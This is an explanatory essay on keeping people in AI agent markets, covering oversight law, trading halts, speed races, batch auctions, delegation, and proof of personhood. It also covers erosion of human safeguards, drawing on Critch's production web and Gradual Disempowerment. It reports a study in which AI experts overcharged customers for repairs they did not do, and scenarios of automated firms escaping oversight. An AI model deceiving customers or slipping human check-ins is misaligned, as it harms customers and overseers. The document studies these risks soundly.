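*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

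A reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still miss errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises the bias. One practical test would be to hide known errors among real cases, as Anthropic's study did. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, r would be about 80%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. A regulator could then set a minimum for r, as well as requiring that someone has a stop button.

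The duty doesn't apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The National Law Review reports that the first group would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect days earlier postponed the date. The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need.

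*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including employment and access to essential private services but not ordinary shopping. An agent that decides which courier gets a job or who gets a loan is therefore more likely to fall under the rules than one that buys bowls.

### Halting a whole market

A checkpoint stops one transaction, but in a crash there may be thousands of bad transactions a second. Financial exchanges deal with this by halting trading for everyone at once. Many of their current rules date from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes how the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes that day and then recovered.

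According to US regulators, the trigger was one large trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 9,000 in the next. If other programs then doubled the volume by passing those contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell 18,000, even though there were no more real buyers than before. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency firms amplified the crash but did not start it.

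At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers came in and prices began to recover. The original program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash. It probably helped by interrupting the feedback loop and giving buyers a moment to return, though a single episode can't show what would have happened without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

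Regulators introduced a longer halt for individual shares. The official report on the crash, in an extract reposted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), describes a pilot scheme that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The pause applied across all US markets so that traders couldn't continue elsewhere. The report also notes that uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would later cancel could affect how people traded.

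An agent market could adopt similar rules. If the price of a type of hotel room fell by half in a minute, the market could stop sales of that room for ten minutes while staff looked for a faulty program. The market should announce in advance which sales it would cancel, so that a traveller who books a cheap room knows whether she can keep it. But people who need a room can't book one during a halt, and sellers who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. A halt also doesn't help slow sellers, because the fastest agent wins again once trading resumes.

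### The race for speed

Being first can be worth a lot of money. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

The profit came from prices that were out of date for an instant. Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares in a fund at $100.00, and a related price in Chicago jumps, which makes the fund worth $100.05. The dealer tries to raise the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. The dealer is racing against many firms, so it usually loses. Dealers charge all investors a little more to cover these losses.

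Budish and colleagues tracked one such opportunity, between two investments that follow the S&P 500. It typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each unit traded hardly changed. Firms' spending on speed affected who got the profit, but didn't reduce it. All the firms would have been better off if none had invested in speed, but each had to keep up with the others.

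*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) later measured the races directly, using messages to the London Stock Exchange, including those that arrived too late. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. There was about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. A typical race lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

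Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this costs investors about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That adds up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They calculate that market designs without such races would make trading 17% cheaper.

Fast trading also has benefits. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the argument that it makes markets more efficient and buying and selling easier. Budish and colleagues claim only that trading costs more than it needs to, not that it costs more than it did before computers.

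Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar race in bargaining, which they call high-frequency negotiation. If an agent that haggles faster gets a better deal, its user will want it to haggle faster still. The potter could never keep up by typing.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues' solution is a batch auction with sealed offers, a single price and a very short interval, such as one second. If two firms react to the same news within that second, the better price wins and not the earlier message. In their model, a speed advantage of δ in a market with a batch interval of τ keeps only this share of its former value:

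δ / τ

A one-millisecond advantage is therefore worth only a thousandth as much when the interval is one second, so hardly anyone would build a $300 million cable to gain it.

A one-second batch puts computers on more equal terms with one another but does almost nothing for people. Budish and colleagues write that ordinary investors might not notice the change. They wanted to depart as little as possible from existing markets, and rejected older proposals for as few as three auctions a day as too radical. Speed bumps have the same limitation. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to Aldridge, which is too short for a person to notice. To include people who type their own offers, the batch interval has to be minutes or hours long.

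No new price can form between auctions. Aldridge explains that prices become outdated if the interval is too long, and some of the race for speed returns if it is too short. In a simulation by Aldridge, traders' total gains were 52% higher on an ordinary open exchange than in batch auctions, partly because batches made even the most urgent traders wait.

Continuous trading can improve a market overall while making it worse for the slower people in it. Taiwan's stock exchange held batch auctions every few seconds until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Aldridge describes a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate. But faster traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

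A batch auction can also exist alongside a faster market without setting any prices. Aldridge reports that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed Europe's periodic auctions and found that 99.9% of orders took their prices from elsewhere. An hourly auction for bowls would give the potter time to reply, but it would be pointless if every offer copied the latest price from an instant market, because the price would already be set.

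### One second against 40 minutes

Suppose Ms Adams wants a set of serving dishes, and her agent posts the request at 10:00. A shop run by software offers a set for $100 one second later. A potter is at her wheel and doesn't see the request until she takes a break. At 10:40 she offers a similar set for $90.

If the agent takes the first offer, as many of the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulation would have, Ms Adams pays $100 and the potter gets nothing. If the market instead closes every hour, both offers are in by 11:00, the potter gets the order and Ms Adams saves $10.

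At 10:00, the agent has no guarantee that a better offer will come. If there is an even chance of one that saves $10, waiting is worth $5 on average, so Ms Adams gains by waiting as long as an hour's delay costs her less than $5. She also needs the $100 offer to stay open until 11:00, or she might end up with no dishes.

The time of the request matters as much as the length of the interval. If Ms Adams's agent posts it at 10:30, the potter answers at 11:10 and misses the close. When requests come in at random times, a seller who needs 40 minutes makes the next hourly close only if the request arrives in the first 20 minutes of the hour:

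1 − 40/60 = 1/3

She would therefore miss two orders in three, although the clock was meant for people like her. The market could fix this by keeping each request open for at least an hour and then clearing it at the next close. Buyers would then wait 90 minutes on average. A simpler rule would close each request one hour after the buyer posts it. That rule works well for a single order of dishes, but a shared closing time is better when many buyers want the same scarce goods.

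Offers also have to stay sealed. If the shop's software could see the potter's $90, it could offer $89.99 a fraction of a second before the close, and speed would decide the sale again.

The market also needs a pricing rule. If it pays the winner what she asked for, Ms Adams saves $10, but the potter may try to guess the shop's price and ask for $99. If it pays the winner the second-lowest offer, the potter has no reason to ask for more than the least she would accept, but she receives $100, so Ms Adams gains nothing by waiting. For occasional purchases like this one, paying what the winner asked is easier to understand and gives the buyer a reason to wait.

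A slower clock doesn't guarantee that the potter wins. Once the shop knows it has to compete on price, it may offer $85 from the start. Ms Adams would then save even more, and the potter would lose the order because of her price, not because she was at her wheel.

### Goods that can wait

Delay does more harm in a stock market than in most shops. Aldridge summarises a model by Du and Zhu in which the best frequency for auctions depends on how often news arrives. A share price may need to change many times a minute because news can come at any moment, whereas the value of a serving dish is unlikely to change within a few hours. For many goods, the main drawback of trading in batches is therefore the buyer's wait, not an outdated price.

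| Purchase | What does an hour's delay cost? | A suitable clock |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting a kitchen next month | Almost nothing | A day or longer |
| Handmade dishes for next week | Little | One hour to one day |
| Concert tickets at a fixed price | Little, if everyone has to wait | One closing time, then a draw |
| A hotel room for tonight | More as the evening approaches | A few minutes |
| A taxi | Most of the value of the ride | Immediate sale |
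| A web page for a fifth of a cent | Far more than the price | Immediate sale |

Concert tickets seem urgent mostly because other people are trying to buy them. The concert is months away, and a seat is worth the same at 11:00 as at 10:00. If the box office collected requests until the evening and then drew lots, people could apply during their lunch break and wouldn't need an agent that buys within seconds. The box office would have to draw lots because the price is fixed, so it couldn't sell to the highest bidders. It would also have to require proof of personhood, or one buyer's agents could enter thousands of times.

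Buyers also differ in how long they can wait. Someone whose oven broke an hour before a dinner party may pay $100 to get a new dish right away. A market could sell in batches by default and offer immediate sale as an option. But if too many buyers chose immediate sale, sellers would stop checking the batch, and competition from faster marketplaces could have the same effect.

### If people send agents into the batch anyway

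One objection is that a slower clock won't keep people in the market, because most of them will use agents anyway. An agent can send an offer to every batch at any hour. If each offer takes the potter ten minutes to prepare, she can make only six an hour. An agent that has seen thousands of batches close may also be better at guessing what price will win.

Agents would probably make most of the offers, as the objection says, but people could still take part, which is the clock's purpose. In a market where the first offer wins, the potter needs an agent to have any real chance. If the market instead collects offers in long enough batches, she can use an agent for convenience or do without. People who do use agents also have less reason to pay for the fastest one, because replying in a hundredth of a second has no advantage over replying in a minute.

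The trading clock can also reduce the delay that checkpoints cause. If the potter's agent drafts an offer at 10:01 and the market closes at 11:00, she can read the draft at 10:40 without delaying anyone. In the pause rule, d is then zero, so more decisions are worth her attention. But if the agent sent her 50 drafts an hour, she would probably approve them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands. The agent would do better to make routine offers within a price range she has set and ask her only about unusual ones, such as one to a café that wants 60 bowls by Friday.

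## Taking part through an agent, without one, or as its hired worker

If the potter's agent makes routine offers within a price range and asks her only about unusual ones, most of her sales will happen without her. She may still be taking part, much like someone selling a house through an estate agent. The house seller sets the lowest price she will accept, hears about the offers and can dismiss the agent. Without those powers, she would hardly be taking part, though the house might still sell.

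### What an agent saves and what it gets wrong

An agent reduces the work of searching and bargaining. Comparing 40 car seats at three minutes each takes a shopper two hours, worth $40 at $20 an hour, while an agent can do it for almost nothing. People who are short of time or find contracts hard to read have the most to gain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that easier searching can make sellers compete harder, which may also lower prices for people who shop without an agent.

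The main argument against delegation is that nobody can tell an agent everything she wants, so it may buy her the wrong goods. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every eventuality. If there are many buyers and their agents' mistakes are independent, the mistakes roughly cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if millions of people use one model that favours items at the top of a page, their agents all err in the same direction and the mistakes don't cancel out.

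Delegated bargaining can also prevent good deals. A person often gains by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than she is, and it is easy to instruct an agent to act this way. Suppose a set of bowls costs the potter $30 to make and is worth $60 to a customer. If the customer's agent won't pay more than $40 and the potter's won't take less than $50, there is no sale, and the potter and customer miss out on a combined gain of $30.

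Delegation also hides the alternatives. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, points out that a shopper who searches a store herself can scroll past the sponsored listings. If she sends an agent, she gets a short list and can't see which products the agent dropped or whether a seller paid to be on the list. Without that information, she may never find out that her agent is bad, even though she could dismiss it if she knew.

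### When AI copies of people search for one another

An agent's errors do more harm when it has to know a person well. Hadfield and Koh cite a result from Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025). In Liang's model, someone is looking for a partner, an employee or a therapist. She can meet a few people herself and choose the best match, or a platform can make an AI copy of everyone, compare her copy with an unlimited number of others, and match her with the person whose copy is closest to hers. Liang proves that if compatibility depends on enough traits, she does better by meeting just two people than by using the platform.

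Each person in the model is a point with k coordinates, one for each trait. The searcher is at the centre, and everyone else is at a random point within a distance of 1. A smaller distance means a better match. Each copy has a random error in every trait, with an average squared error of σ². The expected squared distance between two copies is then

true squared distance + 2kσ²

where the 2 is there because both copies contain errors. If σ² is 0.05, the errors add 0.1 when there is one trait and 15 when there are 150, although the true squared distance is never more than 1.

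If the errors added exactly 15 for every candidate, the ranking would stay the same. But with 150 traits, the added amount typically varies by about 1.7 between candidates, while the true squared distances vary by only about 0.01. The platform therefore picks someone whose errors happen to make her look close, and she is hardly a better match than a random stranger.

The copies are much more useful when there is only one trait. With typical errors of 0.05, a person would have to meet 17 people to do better than an unlimited search of the copies. In a simulation with larger errors (variance σ² = 0.05) and 10,000 candidates, the platform did better than meeting two people when there were few traits, but worse from about 150 traits.

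Even then, two meetings do only slightly better. With 150 traits, the average distance is 0.993 for one random person and 0.990 for the better of two. The model shows that the copies become nearly useless, but it doesn't show that meeting two people is a good way to find a partner.

The result also depends on how extra traits are modeled. Everyone must fit within a distance of 1, so people differ less in each trait as traits are added, while the error per trait stays the same. At 150 traits, a typical difference from the searcher is about 0.08 per trait, and a typical error is 0.22. If adding traits didn't shrink these differences, the errors would be small by comparison and a large search could keep its advantage. Liang also notes that improving the copies' accuracy helps without limit, though adding candidates doesn't.

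Judging by the model, an agent can probably represent someone well when she buys a car seat, because a few features determine whether it suits her. It is less likely to do so when she chooses a childminder, where many traits matter. A shortlist from the platform might not help much either. Liang conjectures that when there are many traits, meeting a few people from the shortlist is about as good as meeting the same number at random.

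Platforms of this kind would also favour people who share more data. Suppose the squared errors are three times as large for people who share little, but still small. By Liang's formula, the platform would pick someone from the group that shares more about 59% of the time if one trait mattered and 85% if five did, even though the two groups are equally suitable. A job applicant who values her privacy might therefore get fewer interviews.

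### Expert markets with people, AI or both

A customer who hires an expert often can't tell whether the advice is honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested such a market with people, AI agents (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or a mixture of the two. The market had the same cheap and expensive repairs as the one with GPT-5.1 agents, and each customer met an expert only once, so experts had no reputation to protect.

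| Customers and experts | Customers who hired an expert, no rules | Customers who hired an expert, experts liable | Share of possible income achieved, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and people | 66% | 78% | 61% |
| People and AI | 44–50% | 77–78% | 37–38% |
| AI and AI | 0% | 100% | No trade |
| People and experts who could use an AI with a disclosed goal | 80% | 87% | 74% |

Without rules, AI experts told to maximise their income always did the cheap repair and charged for the expensive one. AI customers expected to be cheated and stayed away, so no trade took place. Only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat anyone.

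Liability, which obliged experts to solve the problem, brought people back to the AI experts but didn't guarantee them a good price. Groups of customers earned 10.1 in total with human experts, 7.6 with two of the three versions of the AI expert, and 13.7 with the third, which had seen data from markets between AI agents.

The mixed market did best without rules. Human experts in this market could delegate to the AI and choose its goal, such as maximising their own income or the combined income of expert and customer. When customers couldn't see the goal, 53% went to selfish AI experts, which charged less. When they could see it, 11% did, and the share choosing an AI that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%.

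A customer can therefore benefit from dealing with an agent if she knows whose interests it serves. Erlei made sure that the disclosed goal was the real one, but a repair firm could publish one instruction and give its agent another. Disclosure would need to be backed by an audit or by liability for failed repairs.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can also choose how much to delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two decided whether to accept. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, which they were free to ignore:

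- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains in an earlier study, which served as the baseline.

| Help available | Share of players who preferred it | Change in group gains, in percentage points |
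|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |

The other 21% preferred no AI. The paper's abstract calls the delegate's effect significant, but it isn't significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The changes for the adviser and the coach are too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Players did reject much of the coaching, since only 30.5% changed an offer after hearing the comments. But they submitted 71% of the adviser's proposals unchanged. The adviser's help also led to about as many accepted trades as the delegate's, and those trades were worth about as much. The larger difference was in offers people wrote themselves, which produced more value in the delegate games. Good examples from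 the delegates may have improved those offers, or the players who chose to bargain for themselves may have been better at it.

People who made no offers through the delegate earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who did. This evidence is weak for the same reason, but it gives no sign that the delegates exploited people who bargained for themselves.

Preferring the adviser isn't necessarily a mistake, since many players said they wanted to stay in control, and a person may reasonably give up some money for that. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent shows its proposed trade and makes it unless the user vetoes it in time. A market that closes every hour would leave time for a veto.

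### Equal budgets and the envy test

When agents compete for scarce resources, people with more money can outbid everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of an agent currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division. A division passes his envy test if nobody would prefer another person's goods and leftover money to their own.

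Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 coins and need a holiday flat for the same week. One flat is by the beach and the other is in the city. The table shows what each flat is worth to them in coins.

| | Beach flat | City flat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 30 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 |

Ana's agent wins the beach flat for 40 coins, and Ben's gets the city flat for 10. Ana values her flat and remaining 60 coins at 140, and Ben's flat and 90 coins at 120. Ben values his own result at 130 and hers at 120. Neither would swap, so the division passes the test.

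A better agent can still get Ana a better deal. If the city flat costs 10 coins, the division passes the test at any beach flat price from 30 to 60 coins. A skilled agent might pay 30 and a clumsy one 60, a difference of nearly a third of her budget.

Ben may also lose because his agent misunderstands him. Suppose the beach flat is worth 100 to him, but his agent believes it is worth 60 and bids accordingly. The result is the same as before, and the agent reports no envy. Yet Ben would value Ana's result at 160 and his own at 130. Tomašev and colleagues allow a version of the test that checks whether any agent would prefer another's result, which would miss that Ben himself would prefer Ana's.

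They acknowledge that stronger agents may bid better or get more out of the same resource. If two agents each buy an hour of computing, one may use it to save its owner $30 and the other only $10. The allocation still passes the envy test because both owners have identical hours. Equal budgets remove the advantage of being rich in the auction, but owners with better agents can still benefit more.

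The market could reduce that advantage by offering everyone the same bidding agent and by showing people, before the agent bids, the values it has assumed for them. Ben could then correct the assumed value from 60 to 100. The common agent might still estimate some people's values more accurately than others', as in Liang's model, so being able to correct it would especially help people who share little data.

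### Proof that each claimant is one person

Equal budgets give people a reason to mount a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. If 1,000 people share 100,000 coins equally, each gets 100. But if one of them invents 1,000 more people, he controls 1,001 of the 2,000 accounts and gets just over half of the coins, while everyone else's share falls to 50.

Proof of personhood guards against this, and Tomašev and colleagues describe two methods. BrightID checks whether people it has already verified vouch for a newcomer. Worldcoin scans a person's iris with a device called the Orb and turns the pattern into a unique code, which is meant to confirm that the person hasn't already registered, without storing the image.

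Both methods put privacy at risk. A network of people who vouch for one another can reveal who knows whom. An iris scan requires people to trust the device and its operator, and a person can't change her iris the way she can change a stolen password.

Either method may also exclude people. Someone with few friends may find nobody to vouch for her, and someone with an eye disease or no scanner nearby may be unable to use the Orb. In a population of ten million, a system that wrongly rejects one person in 200 would leave 50,000 people without their coins. They would need a way to appeal to a person.

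Offering several methods would exclude fewer people, but someone could then register once with each and collect two or three budgets. The providers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would reduce privacy further. It may be better to accept a few duplicate claims when the budget is small, and to save strict checks for resources valuable enough to attract large-scale fraud.

Proof of personhood also can't stop a person from selling her account. A trader who bought 1,000 real people's coins for a few dollars each would have as much power as one who invented 1,000 people. The market would need to limit transfers between accounts as well.

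### Trading without an agent

Tomašev and colleagues don't specify the additional mechanisms they want for people without agents. Some people will decline to use agents even when the agents cost nothing. In each of Zhu and colleagues' games, between 28% and 38% of players never used the AI to make an offer.

A market could keep a human channel, such as a web page, a telephone line or a counter, for people who don't use an agent. Suppose a shop spends $4 handling an order by telephone and 5 cents handling one from an agent. If one customer in 20 telephones, charging everyone the same price adds about 20 cents to the average order. If half of them telephone, it adds about $2. A same-price rule therefore costs least when few people need it, though a shop with few such customers may be tempted to close the line.

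Guaranteed response times have to match the speed at which goods sell. A hotel's promise to answer emails within a day doesn't help customers if agents book every room in a minute. The hotel could hold a room when a request arrives and keep holding it until the customer has had time to answer its reply. If it keeps some rooms for its web page, it could release any unsold ones to agents shortly before the date.

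"The same price" is harder to define when agents haggle. A seller could offer direct customers the average price agents paid for the same goods over the previous week, which would give people without agents some of the benefit of other people's bargaining. A small seller like the potter could post one price for everyone.

Someone also has to check that the prices are the same. Manchon describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 depending on the shopper, a gap of 20%. Instacart said its price tests were randomised and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report. No single shopper could have seen the gap, so a regulator would need to make test purchases with and without agents.

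### When agents hire people

Agents may also hire people who don't have an agent of their own. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents find, book and pay people for tasks. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two jobs posted there. One person earned $70 for holding a sign in a Budapest square for two hours. Another earned about $10 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, without being told why. The second job works out to about $60 an hour, or about $12 if the worker also spends 40 minutes travelling.

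Agents do little of the hiring so far. An artist posted the job in Budapest, and the site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 adverts on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. According to labels that outsiders can't verify, people had posted 676 of them and agents or bots had posted 72. More than half of the adverts were marked as cancelled. Two competing sites offered almost no work.

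RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 public adverts there on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. That is about one advert for every 1,800 workers, although an advert can seek several people. By December, the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles. Many of those profiles may be inactive, but with so many people available, a worker has little power to ask for better terms.

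The advertised pay also leaves out what a worker has to reveal. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the adverts asked for a photo as proof of the work, 31% for proof of identity and 24% for the use of a personal account. About a fifth required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. Adverts labelled as coming from agents or bots asked more often for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). However, they came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data. The study covers adverts, not completed jobs, so it doesn't show what people earned.

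Bhatt argues in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that people hired by agents are "less in the loop and more on call". A doctor who approves a treatment plan exercises authority, but one whom an agent asks only to check for a fever just supplies a measurement. The agent decides what to ask, and the doctor may never learn what it does with the answer.

Being on call can be a reasonable way to work. A plumber waits for calls and goes where customers send her, but she sets her rates and can turn jobs down. A worker on RentAHuman can choose which adverts to answer, so in that sense she takes part in the market. She has less control if refusing a task lowers her chances of getting the next one, or if she has to stay available without pay. Someone who waits three unpaid hours for a ten-minute job that pays $10 earns about $3 an hour.

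Bhatt proposes that workers should know when an agent is directing them, be able to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks, and receive a minimum rate of pay. The minimum should cover the time workers spend travelling and proving they did the work, or employers could avoid it by advertising very short tasks. Workers would also benefit from seeing what the customer paid. Manchon cites research on 258 Uber drivers in Britain, whose hourly earnings fell after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, while passengers paid more per trip. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Drivers and passengers each saw only their own price, while Uber's system had both.

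Checking work is also risky because the person who approves an agent's decision may be blamed for it. If an agent ranks job applicants and a worker approves its first choice without time to examine the ranking, she could face a discrimination claim. Bhatt would keep the agent's developer responsible in such cases. This is reasonable when the worker can only confirm the answer, but less so when she has the evidence, time and authority to change it.

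Agents also take up the time of some people they haven't hired. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. If each call took two minutes, the calls used more than two and a half hours of staff time that the agent's owner didn't pay for. A minimum wage can't help, because the agent didn't hire the staff. Bhatt suggests limiting how many questions an agent may ask people each hour and requiring it to log them. A restaurant could also publish its ingredients in a form that agents can read, which would leave its staff free to answer calls from human customers.

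## How competition could remove these safeguards

A restaurant that takes calls from people has to pay staff to answer them, and a marketplace with 71 reviewers has to pay the reviewers. Competitors without a phone line or reviewers avoid these costs. If firms that skip such human steps can charge less or move faster, the firms that keep them may lose so much business that they drop the steps too.

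This erosion argument has four premises:

1. Human steps cost time and money.
2. Customers reward speed and low prices.
3. A firm that drops a human step doesn't bear the full loss when something goes wrong.
4. Nobody can exclude the firms that drop it.

If all four conditions hold, safeguards can disappear from a market even though no firm wants to exclude people. If one fails, some safeguards may last. For instance, a firm that had to pay for every bad purchase would often keep its reviewers just to save money.

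### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents an early version of the argument as a story. In the story, technology companies release "management assistants", software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let the software run their staff, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster than the rest and start supplying one another with materials, buildings and power. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of its companies.

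Human safeguards disappear as the companies compete. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. It is hard to sue the companies for harm because their goods are plentiful and cheap. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines don't.

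Critch then describes two variants of the story that end in the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, the banks automate and keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

The repetition is deliberate. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course because it rewards whoever next replaces a slow human step with a fast automated one. Persuading one company to behave better would therefore achieve little. Critch recommends reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and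 finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

The stories illustrate the risk but aren't evidence for it, and AI researchers who replied to the post found gaps in them. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would warn them about where events were heading and seek an agreement with the other companies. Competition might force every company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds, and shareholders could still spend theirs on clean water. Looking after people might also take such a small share of the companies' output that neglecting them would give a company little advantage.

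Critch gives the example of a board that holds regular check-ins with an automated chief executive. The check-ins keep its decisions close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. Every board would prefer all companies to keep their check-ins, but no board can arrange that alone.

The objection is strong against the story's ending, because many agreements would have to fail between the first skipped meeting and a world without drinking water. It is weaker against the early steps, which matter most for agent markets, because a board can stop holding check-ins and a shopper can stop requiring her approval for purchases even if every agent does exactly what its principal asked.

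### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people because people steer them, explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because businesses and states need their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and much of their power as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

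Their account of how this might begin resembles the erosion argument. They expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly unable to compete. Firms that employ people also face payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning to do it. A trainee who thinks agents will soon do all bookkeeping has little reason to spend three years qualifying. If many trainees drop out, firms will later struggle to find anyone who can check the agents' books.

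Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, living on dividends or public payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. The pensioner who owns shares in a market where she can't buy anything would be in this position. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

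A government might try to protect human work, but companies that profit from replacing it can spend some of that profit on influencing the government and public opinion. This makes it harder to rely on regulation to stop the erosion, because the firms with the most to gain from weak rules may also have the most money to lobby for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

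*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters for the claim about whole economies, since people keep their bargaining power wherever machines are worse at the work. It matters less for a marketplace's review desk, because today's agents can already reply within a second. Even without another breakthrough, a marketplace could decide that its human reviewers are too slow.

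Competition can also push standards up. Critch mentions policy research that found historical examples of industries racing to the top or the middle on safety, as well as to the bottom. The direction depends on the incentives firms face.

### When a firm would keep a safeguard

A firm that cares only about profit keeps a safeguard if

b × L ≥ c + m

Here L is the loss the safeguard prevents, b is the share of that loss the firm would bear, c is the safeguard's cost, and m is the profit the firm loses to rivals by keeping the safeguard.

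Suppose a shopping service has people review suspicious orders. Averaged over all its orders, the review prevents a loss of $1.00 and costs 40 cents, so it is worth having. But it also makes the service slower and more expensive, so some customers leave for rivals and the firm loses another 30 cents in profit. The rivals gain that 30 cents, so it is not a loss to society. If the firm bears half of the losses from bad orders, the review saves it only 50 cents and costs it 70, so it drops the review.

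| What changes? | Loss the firm avoids | Cost plus profit lost to rivals | Does it keep the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | $0.70 | No |
| The firm is liable for the full loss | $1.00 | $0.70 | Yes |
| An enforced rule binds all its rivals too | $0.50 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Software halves the cost of the review | $0.50 | $0.50 | Only just |
| Customers prefer the review, which brings in 10 cents of extra profit | $0.50 | $0.30 | Yes |

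Full liability works because it makes the firm care about its customers' losses as much as its own. In this example the firm would keep the review if it bore at least 70% of the loss. A rule for everyone instead leaves half of the loss with customers but removes the penalty for being careful, so a firm that bears 40% of the loss would have enough reason to keep the review.

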